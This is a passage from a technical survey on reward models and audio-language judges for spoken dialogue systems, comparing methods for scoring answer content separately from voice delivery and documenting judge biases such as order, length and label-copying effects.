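Listeners separated the answers less sharply than readers did, but Chatterbox, the most expressive voice, narrowed that difference by about 61%: (36.7 − 29.3) / (41.4 − 29.3) = 0.61. A flat voice may make answers seem more alike than they are. This result is tentative because the difference between Chatterbox and the original voice was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chatterbox also has a different speaker and much faster speech, so expressiveness may not be the cause. Its pitch varied more from clip to clip than any other voice's, which is a drawback because the procedure depends on holding delivery constant.

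The results for length are more worrying, because the advantage of longer answers differed significantly between voices, from 1.8 points with the male Kokoro voice to 6.7 with Chatterbox. A developer who used Chatterbox would therefore give longer answers a bigger advantage, even though both answers in every pair had the same voice. Longer answers gained most with the two fastest voices, perhaps because a long answer is less tedious at 200 words per minute than at 140. Four voices are too few to confirm that explanation.

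A poor voice also makes ratings noisier. Given the reliabilities in the table, a panel needs about 8 listeners to reach a reliability of .75 with the original voice, but about 17 with Serena, whose sound quality listeners rated 18.5 points lower. These estimates are imprecise because they come from 30 prompts, but a pilot test of several voices would cost little compared with doubling the panel.

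A developer can draw a voice at random for each pair and use it for both replies, instead of using one voice for the whole dataset. The quirks of any one voice then affect only a fraction of the data. The voices can come from a pool like the one in *AudioJudge* (2025), which drew at random from 12 voices to turn written chatbot conversations into speech.

### Speaking each text in each delivery

A fuller design has each text spoken in each delivery, which shows whether the voice changes how much people care about content. In the following invented example, listeners rate a correct and a wrong answer, each in a flat voice and a warm one, from 1 to 100:

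| | Flat voice | Warm voice | Gain from warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Wrong answer | 45 | 70 | 25 |
| Gain from being correct | 15 | 5 | |

A test in the flat voice alone would show a 15-point advantage for the correct answer. It would not show that this advantage shrinks to 5 points in the warm voice, which may be the voice users actually hear. Warmth helps the wrong answer by 25 points and the correct one by only 15, perhaps because a friendly voice makes listeners less critical. The difference, 15 − 25 = −10 points, is the interaction between warmth and correctness.

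The example also shows why there may be no single answer to how much of the win was due to the voice. Suppose the original replies were the correct answer in a flat voice, which scored 60, and the wrong answer in a warm voice, which scored 70. Starting from the correct answer, changing the voice first adds 15 points for warmth, and then changing the words subtracts 5 for the error. Changing the words first subtracts 15 for the error, and then changing the voice adds 25 for warmth. Both orders add up to the 10-point margin, but the amount due to the voice depends on which change comes first.

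The best voice for a content reward would be the one in which listeners notice content most. In this example that is the flat voice, but the Chatterbox result hints that an expressive voice could sometimes work better. Only testing both voices can show which works better for a given set of replies.

The fuller design also guarantees that good words appear with bad delivery and the reverse, which a reward model needs in order to learn separate weights for the two. But it requires four clips per pair instead of two, and more listeners, because no one should hear the same text twice. Estimating an interaction also takes far more data than estimating a simple difference. In one set of Broukhim and colleagues' audio data, different people's ratings of the same clip had a standard deviation of about 23 points. With nine separate listeners per clip, each average would have a standard error of 23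 / √9 ≈ 7.7, and the interaction, which combines four averages, would have one of about 15. A 10-point interaction would be too small to detect in any single pair. Averaging over 100 pairs would reduce the standard error to about 1.5, or somewhat more if the interaction differs between pairs. So a developer can use the design on a sample to learn how a voice affects judgments in general, then label the rest of the data in whichever voice turns out best.

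Producing the deliveries is also difficult. A warm reading of a list of side effects may differ in pitch, pace and loudness from a warm reading of a condolence, so a developer cannot apply one "warm" setting to every text. Someone would need to check that listeners hear both readings as equally warm.

### Adjusting for measured prosody

A cheaper alternative is to leave the original recordings alone and correct for their differences statistically. The developer measures features such as pitch variation and speaking rate in each reply, then adds the differences to the Bradley-Terry formula:

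P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + g₁ × difference in pitch variation + g₂ × difference in speaking rate + …)

The developer estimates each coefficient g jointly with the rewards from the votes. In the earlier example about two medicines, the accurate answer trailed by 0.5. If the fitted coefficients attribute 1.5 to the other reply's voice, the corrected difference is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, which puts the accurate answer ahead.

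The method is well established for text. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) used it to adjust Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes between written answers, for length and three kinds of formatting. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, and the next largest was 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th place to 11th. The version that Gosai and colleagues use for spoken replies adjusts for play order, length and formatting, but not for pitch, pace or loudness. It also combines all of a model's voices into one score.

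Girard and colleagues come closest to fully adjusting for speech. Their model includes seven features: pauses between clauses, pauses within clauses, speaking rate, lengthening at the ends of phrases, pitch variation, the slope of the final pitch, and variation in emphasis. It also has separate terms for each voice and for each listener's opinion of each system. Because both agents in a trial spoke the same words, the coefficients cannot reflect differences in wording.

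Ordinary votes lack that protection. If models that give better answers also tend to speak faster, the coefficient for speaking rate will include some of the effect of answer quality, and adjusting for speaking rate will remove that effect too. LMSYS acknowledge a similar problem with length, since longer answers may really be better. A developer could avoid this by estimating the coefficients from pairs with identical words and then applying them to ordinary votes. But coefficients estimated from customer-service calls may be wrong for a bedtime story or a medical emergency.

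The formula can also correct only for the features the developer measures, and two clips can match on all seven and still differ in warmth or sarcasm. The basic version uses the same coefficients for every reply, so it cannot represent the two-by-two example, in which warmth adds 15 points to one answer and 25 to the other. It would also remove credit for a lively voice whether or not liveliness suits the user.

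In a ranking, r is one number per model, but in a reward model trained on recordings, r can itself depend on pitch and pace. The votes are then not enough to determine how much of their effect belongs in r and how much in the g terms. Computing r from the transcript alone solves this, though the transcripts then need the same careful correction as they do for resynthesis.

### Training on neutral-voice labels

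No published study appears to have trained a spoken dialogue model on choices between neutral-voice versions of its replies. In the closest precedent, Cho and colleagues had listeners compare synthetic recordings of replies, but the replies were originally text, and the trained models produced text.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, used a Japanese translation of the same votes, and pairs that a language model had scored, to train a model that takes speech as input and writes a reply for a text-to-speech system to read. On a test with only 34 questions, an automatic judge's score for how well the replies suited speech rose from 2.91 to 3.44 out of 5. Nearly all of the gain required both the training and an instruction to write for speech, since either one alone raised the score by 0.06 or less. On a related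 test that did not ask for a spoken style, the score fell from 3.97 to 3.78.

*Align-SLM* (2024) trained a speech-producing model on preference pairs. It transcribed several spoken continuations of each prompt, had a text language model score the transcripts, and built the pairs from those scores. Scoring transcripts keeps delivery out of the score, but this method does not show whether labels from neutral-voice audio would work better.

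A reward model trained on neutral-voice labels can still learn to favor nice voices if its input is the original recordings. Those voices didn't influence the labels, but if the systems with better answers also have better voices, the model can use voice to predict which reply was chosen. Giving the model the transcript or the neutral recording instead prevents this.

The reward would also do nothing to preserve the dialogue model's own voice during training. If people correct every transcript, a barely intelligible reply can earn the same reward as a clear one. GRPO applies the reward to the sound of a reply as well as its words, so delivery could drift toward whatever happened to accompany good answers.

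### Strong on invariance, no measure of fit

Resynthesis does very well on the invariance test. If a flat and a warm recording of the same answer yield the same transcript, a system like Kokoro turns both into an identical clip, and any difference in score comes from listener noise. The weak point is the transcript, because mumbling in one recording can change the words the neutral voice speaks.

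Resynthesis cannot pass the fit test because it produces no delivery score. If a recipe is whispered to a parent with a sleeping baby in one reply and spoken at full volume in another, both replies become the same clip. To score delivery, the developer has to collect separate judgments from people who hear both the user's spoken prompt and the original reply.

Resynthesis passes the trade-off test as long as the neutral-voice score is the whole reward, because a better voice then doesn't raise the reward. It no longer passes once the developer adds a delivery score, because a large enough bonus for the voice can again outweigh a worse answer.

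## Asking an audio-language model to judge one aspect at a time

Resynthesis still needs one round of human ratings for the words and a second round for the delivery. An audio-language model can rate both far more cheaply, and a developer can try to keep the two judgments apart by asking for them separately. This takes no training, only different prompts, but it relies on the model basing each rating only on the aspect named in the prompt.

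Research on text judges gives some reason to ask about each aspect separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly has its judges assess one criterion at a time, following earlier advice that this avoids halo effects. Scores for different qualities can still affect each other. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve language models scored essays on several traits, and the trait scores correlated at .26 on average after accounting for the essays' overall quality.

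### Three prompts and a majority vote

*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares two spoken replies by running the same model three times, each time with a different prompt. With the content prompt, the model judges accuracy, completeness, organisation and language use. It is told to ignore pitch, pace, accent and emotion, and to pretend that it is reading transcripts. With the expressive-fit prompt, it works out what tone, pace or accent the user requested, then compares how well the two voices supply it, ignoring the words. With the speech-quality prompt, it judges only clarity, naturalness, fluency, pronunciation and noise. In each run the model picks a reply or declares a tie, and the majority verdict wins.

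To test the method, the team built SpeakBench, a set of 82 spoken instructions such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper. Four annotators, all colleagues or collaborators of the team, made 508 comparisons between replies from 13 systems. Manakul and colleagues then ranked the systems by how often people preferred them and again by the automatic judge's verdicts, and measured how well the rankings matched:

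rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, a single general prompt gave a correlation of 0.846 and the three prompts gave 0.912. For 13 systems, the sum of squared rank differences fell from 56 to 32. Correcting the positions of a few systems is enough to produce that change, so the gain might not recur with other systems. Adding four worked examples to the prompts lowered Gemini's correlation to 0.857 but raised GPT-4o-Audio's from 0.802 to 0.846.

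Even with an agreement of 0.912, the human and judge rankings differ in places. People ranked a system that chains speech recognition, Llama 3 and text-to-speech seventh, while the judge ranked it third.

### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

Training needs correct verdicts on individual replies, and a high correlation across systems is weak evidence that the judge gives them. Random mistakes mostly cancel out when a developer averages hundreds of comparisons per system, but in training each mistake still gives the wrong signal about a particular reply.

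Manakul and colleagues' other test, ChatbotArena-Spoken, shows that a model can rank chatbots well overall but judge individual comparisons poorly. The test uses written chatbot conversations read aloud by a text-to-speech system, along with the votes people originally cast on the text. On about 7,800 comparisons, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, but it agreed with the human voter only 56% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts, a win for either chatbot or a tie, would score 33%. Qwen2-Audio scored 33% and still reached a correlation of 0.62. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the votes, but a model that matches voters no better than chance is useless as a reward, even if its overall ranking correlates with theirs.

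The judges also had consistent biases. All four models tested chose the longer reply more often than the shorter one in pairs that voters had called a tie. GPT-4o-Audio did so by 49% to 38%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash by 56% to 39%. When Manakul and colleagues played each pair in both orders, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first reply both times in 18% of pairs and the second both times in 5%. The figures for GPT-4o-Audio were 9% and 4%.

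Order mattered more when the question was about sound. When asked which of two clips had faster speech, GPT-4o-Audio chose the second clip in both orders 49% of the time. Its accuracy on that task was 47% without examples, compared with 78% for people. A prompt about delivery is not much use if the model can't detect the difference. Order also affects models built to judge speech. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which compared clips on one vocal attribute at a time, SpeechJudge's accuracy differed by 29 percentage points depending on whether the correct clip came first or second.

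Scoring replies one at a time, as GRPO requires, is even harder for the judge. On a test of how natural synthetic speech sounds, Manakul and colleagues' judge picked the better of two clips 70.5% of the time when it compared them directly. When it scored each clip alone, it gave the better one a higher score only 52.8% of the time, counting ties as half.

### Two votes for the voice, one for the content

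Majority voting has a more basic flaw for this purpose, because two of the three votes concern delivery. In the earlier example of the two medicines, the accurate answer gets the content vote, but the vague one gets the votes for expressive fit and speech quality. The vague answer wins two to one, and would still win if it were dangerously wrong. Content can decide the result only when the delivery votes differ or at least one is a tie. The delivery votes will often agree, since a polished voice tends to sound both natural and expressive.

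This weighting is defensible on SpeakBench, where every instruction asks for something vocal, but it would be a bad default for an assistant that answers medical questions.

Voting also compounds the order bias. If the model picks the first clip whenever it can't detect a difference in delivery, that clip will get both delivery votes and win regardless of the content vote. A developer should run every pair in both orders and treat a reversed verdict as a tie.

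### Describing the sound to a text model

Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, give the judge a written description of each reply instead of the audio. In their system, TRACE, a speech recognizer transcribes the reply, and small specialised programs estimate its emotion, accent and audio quality and measure its pitch, loudness and pace. One description includes a transcript, an emotion score of 1.0 for neutral, an average pitch of 139 Hz and a rate of 170 words per minute.

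A text model reads the user's request and the descriptions of both replies. It then compares the replies on content, voice quality and expressive fit, which the paper calls paralinguistics. For each aspect, it can choose either reply or answer "both good" or "both bad". Having two kinds of tie distinguishes a pair of excellent replies from a pair of useless ones. A fixed rule, not the model, combines the three verdicts into an overall one, and Chandra and colleagues use a different rule for each of their datasets.

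On SpeakBench, content decides. If the content verdict is a tie of either kind, expressive fit decides, and then voice quality. On S2S-Arena, a set of 314 English comparisons with more emphasis on tone, the rule is a cap: a reply counts as acceptable overall only if the verdicts on content and expressive fit both allow it. In this scheme, a verdict for A marks A as acceptable and B as not, so opposite verdicts rule out both replies. The table applies each rule to some possible verdicts:

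| Content | Expressive fit | Voice quality | Majority vote | Content first | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | B | A | Both bad |
| A | Both good | B | No majority | A | A |
| Both good | B | A | No majority | B | B |
| Both bad | B | B | B | B | Both bad |

Chandra and colleagues also tried majority voting on the same verdicts. Replacing voting with the content-first rule raised TRACE's agreement with human overall verdicts from 66.5% to 68.6% on SpeakBench, and replacing it with the cap raised agreement from 40.4% to 57.0% on S2S-Arena. Both rules also raised agreement for judges that heard the audio and for judges that read only the transcripts.

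### How far judges agree with people

Two students gave the human verdicts, each rating one dataset on the same three dimensions and then overall. A second independent rating of a random subset shows how often people agree. The table gives the percentage of matching verdicts. All three judges use Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "always both bad" rows are calculated from the paper's label counts.

| | Content | Voice quality | Expressive fit | Overall |
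|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SpeakBench** | | | | |
| Human and human | 76.0 | 60.0 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| TRACE | 63.2 | 50.4 | 39.6 | 68.6 |
| Judge hearing audio | 62.5 | 45.6 | 21.4 | 61.1 |
| Judge reading transcripts only | 60.4 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 62.7 |
| Always "both bad" | 17.3 | 14.3 | 77.1 | 17.1 |
| **S2S-Arena** | | | | |
| Human and human | 73.3 | 48.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| TRACE | 58.0 | 51.6 | 48.1 | 57.0 |
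| Judge hearing audio | 58.9 | 52.5 | 37.7 | 47.5 |
| Judge reading transcripts only | 57.0 | 55.1 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| Always "both bad" | 25.5 | 4.5 | 55.1 | 57.6 |

The three judges perform about equally well on content, but all fall well short of human agreement. Access to the audio adds little, as one would hope for a judgment about words.

TRACE appears to help most with expressive fit, but the comparison with chance overstates its advantage. Chandra and colleagues set chance at 25% because there are four possible answers. However, the SpeakBench annotator marked both replies as bad on expressive fit in 383 of 497 pairs, so a program that always gave that answer would score 77%, almost twice TRACE's score. Always giving the most common answer would also match TRACE's overall result on S2S-Arena. The 82% human agreement on expressive fit is probably also high partly because one answer is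 so common.

TRACE was better than the judge given audio at rejecting pairs of bad replies, but worse at picking the winner when there was one, which is the skill pairwise training depends on. When people judged both S2S-Arena replies to be bad overall, TRACE wrongly picked a winner 49% of the time, compared with 71% for the audio judge. When there was a real winner, TRACE picked it 73.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the audio judge.

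Much of TRACE's success on S2S-Arena comes from the emotion estimates. Removing them lowered its agreement on expressive fit from 48.1% to 32.8% and its overall agreement from 57.0% to 42.4%. On SpeakBench, however, removing them raised agreement on expressive fit from 39.6% to 46.2%.

### Wrong labels in the description

A judge that relies on an emotion label will repeat the label's mistakes. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, using six audio-language models and descriptions modelled on TRACE's. They asked each model to name the emotion in each of 240 clips, in which actors spoke neutral sentences with eight different emotions.

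With a description of pitch, loudness and similar features but no emotion label, the judges had an accuracy of 13% to 19%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Adding an emotion classifier's label raised five of them to 80%, exactly the classifier's own accuracy. The judges were evidently copying the label and making little use of the acoustic details.

Park and colleagues then inserted wrong labels and also played the clip, so that a judge could check the label by listening. They repeated the experiment with recordings in four languages and wrong language labels:

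| Judge | Emotion: audio alone | Emotion: audio and wrong label | Language: audio alone | Language: audio and wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 68% | 38% | 99% | 97% |
| Voxtral-Small | 17% | 0% | 3% | 72% |

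Five judges' accuracy on emotion fell to 10% or below, although the correct answer was audible. Audio-Flamingo-3, the best at recognizing emotion unaided, held up best but still lost almost half its accuracy. Four judges almost always rejected the wrong language label.

Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label when they can't verify it from the audio. That explanation fits the emotion results, but the language results are less clear because the description also included a transcript, which shows whether the speaker is using French or Japanese. Gemini 3 Flash rejected every wrong language label even without audio. A safer reading is that judges reject a wrong label when other evidence plainly contradicts it, which tone of voice rarely does.

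TRACE gives the judge scores for several emotions but no audio, and asks for a comparison, so the experiment doesn't test TRACE itself. Still, a judge that can't hear the audio can't catch the classifier's errors. A developer who trains on TRACE's judgments could teach the dialogue model to score well on an emotion classifier.

Supplying a label as a reference answer caused a similar problem. GPT-Audio repeated a wrong emotion label 45% of the time when the label came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions.

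### Judges that always choose the same slot

Park and colleagues also played pairs of clips in both orders, joined into one recording with a tone between them. The judges had to pick the clean clip over a noisy one, the angry clip over a neutral one, the more natural of two voices, or the clip that matched a given speaker. These are easy comparisons. In the naturalness pairs, for example, human ratings differed by at least a full point.

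Qwen3-Omni-Thinking always chose the clip in the same position, whichever order the two clips were in, on all four tasks. Audio-Flamingo-3 did the same for every pair when comparing clean with noisy clips and when matching speakers, and for 87% of the naturalness pairs. On emotion it did so for only 10% of pairs and found the angry clip in 95% of trials, so a developer who tested it only on emotion would have trusted it too much. GPT-Audio chose the same position in both orders for 97% of the clean-and-noisy pairs. Gemini 3 Flash was the most reliable, doing so for 5% of the clean-and-noisy pairs, but it still did so for 42% of the naturalness pairs.

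Manakul and colleagues recommended joining the clips because it improved GPT-4o-Audio's accuracy on several tasks, but joining doesn't reliably help other models. With separate files, GPT-Audio kept to one slot in only 61% of the clean-and-noisy pairs, but it chose the clean clip only 39% of the time. On speaker matching, separate files raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 17% to 100%. The format therefore needs testing for each model and each question.

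### Do judges ignore what the prompt tells them to ignore?

The best evidence that audio-language models can judge content separately from delivery comes from ChatbotArena-Spoken, where the judge is prompted to consider only content. GPT-4o-Audio matched human votes 57.3% of the time when given the replies as text and 55.6% when given them as audio, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched them 56.8% and 56.1% of the time. If the voices had strongly affected the verdicts, accuracy should have fallen further with audio. But the voices were all clean and synthetic, and the developers had assigned them at random, so the judges had little to ignore. A dialogue model in training can produce differences in delivery that sway a judge far more.

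The same prompt also told the judges to disregard length and order, but they still showed the biases above. Such an instruction may reduce a bias, but it is not enough to remove it.

Studies of other judgments have found similar results. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) had models rate music clips separately for quality and for how well they matched a text prompt. Pairing a clip with the wrong prompt should lower only the prompt-match score. For four smaller models, the quality score dropped by at most 0.11 points, but Qwen3-Omni's dropped by 1.05. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), changing the prosody of spoken dialogues while keeping the words fixed shifted some models' safety scores, and the direction varied by model. Some of these shifts may be legitimate, since a threatening tone can change what a sentence means. Research on loudness and emotion tests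 more directly which voices judges prefer.

Judgments of delivery can depend on the words too. *Heard but Not Heeded* estimates that the words accounted for 97.7% of the influence on Qwen2-Audio's labels for tone, against 27.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were many more sentences than tones, but the gap between the models remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A judge like Qwen2-Audio may therefore score the content again when it is asked to score expressive fit.

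A judge's explanation isn't enough to show whether it followed the instruction to judge only one aspect. Huo and colleagues found that changes in loudness affected the choices of one judge, UniSRM, even though its explanations never used words such as "loud" or "quiet".

### Giving each judgment only the evidence it needs

If a developer gives the content judge a transcript and no audio, the judge doesn't have to be trusted to obey an instruction to ignore delivery. This need not reduce accuracy, since both models above did slightly better with the original text than with speech. But the transcript must be accurate. When Manakul and colleagues used a small, error-prone speech recognizer, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy dropped to 53.1%.

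With that change, the content score passes the invariance test, apart from transcription errors. Neither published method guarantees this. *AudioJudge* includes the recording with its content prompt, so passing depends on whether the model follows the instruction to judge only content. TRACE's model reads the transcript alongside the emotion and quality scores and gives all its judgments in one answer, so a description of a warm voice can influence the content judgment. Running TRACE's three judgments separately, with only the transcript for content, would fix this with little extra computation.

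The expressive-fit prompt in *AudioJudge* suits the fit test because it starts from what the user requested. But SpeakBench tests only explicit requests read by a synthetic voice, so it can't show whether the judge would notice that a user is upset about the new mall. TRACE describes the sound of the replies but not of the user's speech, so its judge would miss the anger unless the text of the request mentioned it. The separate verdicts on speech quality don't take the situation into account. Low accuracy on expressive fit is another reason to check either method against human judgments before using it as a delivery reward.

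Majority voting fails the trade-off test. The content-first rule passes whenever the content judge names a winner, but TRACE's prompt restricts this to a "clear and obvious difference". Smaller differences count as ties, and the rule then picks the reply with the better voice. It does the same when both answers are unacceptable, and a developer should discard those pairs instead of training on them. The cap never lets a better voice beat better content, but it can also keep better content from winning. In the medicine example, it marks both replies as bad, so the dialogue model learns nothing from the accurate one.

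## Reward models trained to score content and delivery separately

Prompted judges often misread tone of voice, but training on labelled examples can improve them a great deal. Training also lets a developer choose where the labels come from, so whoever labels the content need never hear the voice. Four published models for scoring spoken dialogue use this kind of training: WavReward, SageLM, SDiaReward and the Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model. All four start from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open audio-language model, but they differ in what they take in and what they return:

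| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| WavReward | The user's speech and one spoken reply | One score: 1, 3 or 5 |
| SageLM | The user's request as text, and two spoken replies | A winner or a tie on each of five aspects, with an explanation |
| SDiaReward | Speech and transcripts of a whole conversation, and a prompt naming a criterion | One number for that criterion |
| Dual-Axis | A recording with the user and the assistant on separate channels | Two written analyses and one score: 0 or 1 |

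Only SageLM gives one verdict on the substance of a reply and another on its voice.

### WavReward: one score for words and voice

Ji and colleagues trained WavReward on ChatReward-30K, a dataset with three replies to the same user. GPT-4 wrote a relevant reply to be spoken in a suitable voice (score 5), a relevant reply of similar quality to be spoken in a deliberately unsuitable voice (3), and an irrelevant reply (1). Text-to-speech systems voiced the replies, and five people checked the words, audio and scores.

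WavReward learns through GRPO, the same algorithm that trains dialogue models, but here the algorithm rewards judgments instead of replies. For each dialogue, WavReward produces several judgments, each with some reasoning and a score. Apart from a fixed bonus for following the output format, a judgment earns

reward = 10 × exp(−(predicted score − correct score)² / (2σ²))

where σ controls how quickly the reward falls. If σ were 2, an exact score would earn 10, a score two points off would earn 6.1, and a score four points off would earn 1.4. Giving full marks to an irrelevant reply therefore costs far more than overlooking an unsuitable voice. But mistaking an irrelevant reply for a relevant one in the wrong voice is only a two-point error, so it costs no more than a mistake about the voice.

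WavReward gave the correct score to 90.8% of test replies in dialogues about content, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o-audio. The bad replies are obviously bad, which makes this result less impressive. In one example, a user asks about gift-giving customs in Britain, and the irrelevant reply is about a pet turtle that learned to salsa dance. A model that can reject this reply may still miss a subtler error, such as one about two medicines.

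WavReward was also correct on 80.8% of 120 real conversations, against 57.6% for GPT-4o-audio. Those conversations came from two systems, and LLaMA-Omni's replies were mostly poor while Kimi-Audio's were mostly good, so a judge could do fairly well by recognizing which system was speaking.

A developer could extract a rough content score by treating 1 as wrong content and 3 and 5 as right content. This score would pass the invariance test only if the reward model never gave a relevant reply a 1 because of an unsuitable voice. Ji and colleagues report how often the model's score is exactly right, which doesn't separate that mistake from others.

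WavReward takes the user's audio as input as well as the reply's, so it has the inputs to judge whether the reply's voice suits the user. In a quarter of its data, the user's needs are implicit, as when a caller is crying. Its accuracy on these dialogues was 74.3%. If a third of the test replies are irrelevant and WavReward identifies all of them, its accuracy on the rest is only (0.743 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 61%. The remaining replies differ in whether the voice suits the user, and guessing would score 50% on them.

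### SageLM: content labels from text

*SageLM* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its content labels from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 written instructions with four answers each. GPT-4 had already rated the text of every answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Seven text-to-speech systems read the answers aloud, and the higher-rated answer in each pair was labeled as preferred. The ratings were based only on text, so a halo effect from a pleasant voice can't have influenced these labels.

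The delivery labels come from the settings used to make the audio. An instruction specifies one of five emotions, a male or female voice, or a cartoon character such as Donald Duck. A reply in the requested style beats one in a wrong style, and two replies tie if both match the request or both miss it. Because the requests include sad, angry and fearful voices as well as happy ones, a judge that always scored lively speech higher would do badly.

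SageLM learned to reproduce the correct label for each example and an explanation written by another language model. The first stage of training used 316,544 examples about content, and the second added 4,270 about delivery. Ge and colleagues name one aspect in each training prompt, much as *AudioJudge* does, but SageLM also learns what each aspect means from the examples.

The SageLM team also tried GRPO but rejected it because the explanation contradicted the score in 39 of the 100 judgments they read from a GRPO-trained version. The training had rewarded the score and the format but not the reasoning. SageLM's explanations matched its verdicts about 91% of the time. Even a matching explanation can leave out what swayed the verdict, as Huo and colleagues found with *UniSRM* (2026), a newer speech reward model that also scores several dimensions.

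On 728 content comparisons, SageLM's verdict was correct 71% of the time, compared with 61% for a pipeline that transcribed the replies with the speech recognizer Whisper and passed the transcripts to GPT-4o. On delivery, SageLM scored 96% for emotion and 99% for gender and cartoon voices. However, the wrong emotion was always either neutral or from the opposite group, such as sad instead of happy, so these results don't show that SageLM can distinguish a gentle voice from a merely quiet one.

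Training a smaller version on content alone raised its content accuracy from 36.5% to 70.6% and lowered its delivery accuracy from 37.8% to 30.0%. Its delivery score rose on a second measure, which gives half credit when only one of the two verdicts is a tie, so the model was probably declaring more ties and picking fewer wrong winners. Adding the delivery examples then raised delivery accuracy to 93.4% and lowered content accuracy only slightly, to 69.9%. However, the voice could still be causing some of the roughly 30% of content judgments that the model gets wrong.

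Ge and colleagues also give the best argument for letting a content judge hear the audio. They compared answers from Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni to requests new to SageLM. SageLM matched human annotators 81% of the time, and the Whisper pipeline 54%. Kimi-Audio's hoarse voice and speaking rate caused Whisper to garble its answers, and GPT-4o then favoured Qwen2.5-Omni. In one transcript, advice about stress included the phrase "a stress-free, self-care bake". An uncorrected transcript can therefore let delivery affect a score meant to exclude it. But the voice can also sway people who judge such answers by listening, so SageLM's agreement with them doesn't prove that its content verdict ignores the voice.

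SageLM can pass only part of the fit test because it receives the user's request as text, not audio. It can favor a delighted reply to someone who says they won a million dollars, since the words reveal the mood. But the text alone doesn't show whether a user who mentions a new mall near their house is pleased or angry.

### SDiaReward: human recordings and casual wording

Lu and colleagues say that modality-awareness, one of SDiaReward's two criteria, covers content adequacy, coherence and spoken naturalness. But each training pair consists of a conversation between real people and a synthetic version with the same words, and the human recording is always labelled as better. Since the words are identical, the model can't learn from these pairs which answer has better content. Lu and colleagues assessed content only when filtering the data, by discarding conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro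 rated below 3 out of 5 for content or coherence.

The other criterion, colloquialness, concerns word choice. Language models wrote 2,500 dialogues in a formal style and then rewrote them as casual speech with the same meaning. A text-to-speech system read both versions with the same settings, and the casual version was always preferred. The two criteria reward sounding like a human recording and using casual language, so a vague answer about the two medicines could do well on both.

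SDiaReward averages the network's internal representations of a conversation and converts the average to a single score. The prompt determines which criterion the score measures. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss with an extra term, described below. The larger version chose the labelled winner in 96.6% of modality pairs and 97.2% of colloquialness pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, scored 72.6% and 98.8%.

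SageLM scored about 50% on both. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because SageLM is specialized for single turns, but it was also never trained to score human recordings or casual wording higher. Two models' "delivery" scores may therefore measure different qualities.

People agreed with the labels less often than SDiaReward did. Three annotators judged each of 20 randomly chosen pairs and agreed with the label 76.7% of the time on average. The sample is small, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, but it suggests that SDiaReward learned to recognize human recordings more than to predict what people like. The difference matters because sounding human was not enough to make people want to talk to an agent in the customer-service study by Girard and colleagues. Recognizing human recordings is also of limited use in training a dialogue model, because the model's replies are all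 synthetic.

Lu and colleagues argue that SDiaReward does more than detect synthetic audio. When they tested it with three text-to-speech systems that were absent from its training data, it scored the human recording higher in 91% to 98% of pairs. A standard deepfake detector reached only 39% on one of the three. This shows that SDiaReward doesn't depend on the quirks of a single system, but every pair still compared human speech with synthetic speech. A more informative test would compare two human recordings, one suited to the conversation and one not.

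Lu and colleagues cut or pad the audio to 30 seconds, but the average conversation lasts 40 seconds. If the cut removes the end, the model may have to score the final turn without its audio, although it still has the transcript.

### The bias towards cleaner recordings

The Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent the bias that Lu and colleagues warn about, towards studio recordings over noisier YouTube audio, because adding five points to every studio score would leave the loss on studio pairs unchanged. Their remedy is to penalize scores whose sum is far from zero:

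loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) + 0.01 × (r_winner + r_loser)²

A pair scored 5.5 and 4.5 has the same difference as a pair scored 0.5 and −0.5, so the first term of the loss is the same for both. The second term adds 0.01 × 10² = 1 for the high pair and nothing for the centred pair. Training therefore pulls the scores of both studio and YouTube pairs towards zero.

With the penalty, the average winning score fell from 5.03 to 0.32, but scores were still not comparable between sources. Winning scores clustered around 0.8 for YouTube recordings, while the median for scripted studio recordings was about −0.24. The penalty raised overall accuracy from 95.4% to 96.7% for the larger model but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.1% for the smaller one.

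Centring also can't remove a bias that helps the model pick the winner within a pair. In the YouTube pairs, the human clip was recorded in a real room and passed through noise-reduction software, while the synthetic clip was generated from text. Any leftover noise or trace of processing could identify the winner, and SDiaReward got every YouTube pair right. A developer could reduce this risk by adding the same background noise to both clips and passing both through the same software.

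The fit test exposes a similar weakness. SDiaReward has access to the earlier conversation but can identify the preferred version without it, because the human version is preferred in every context. To make the model use the conversation, the training data would have to include the same human recording in a conversation where it sounds wrong.

### The Dual-Axis model: meaning and timing

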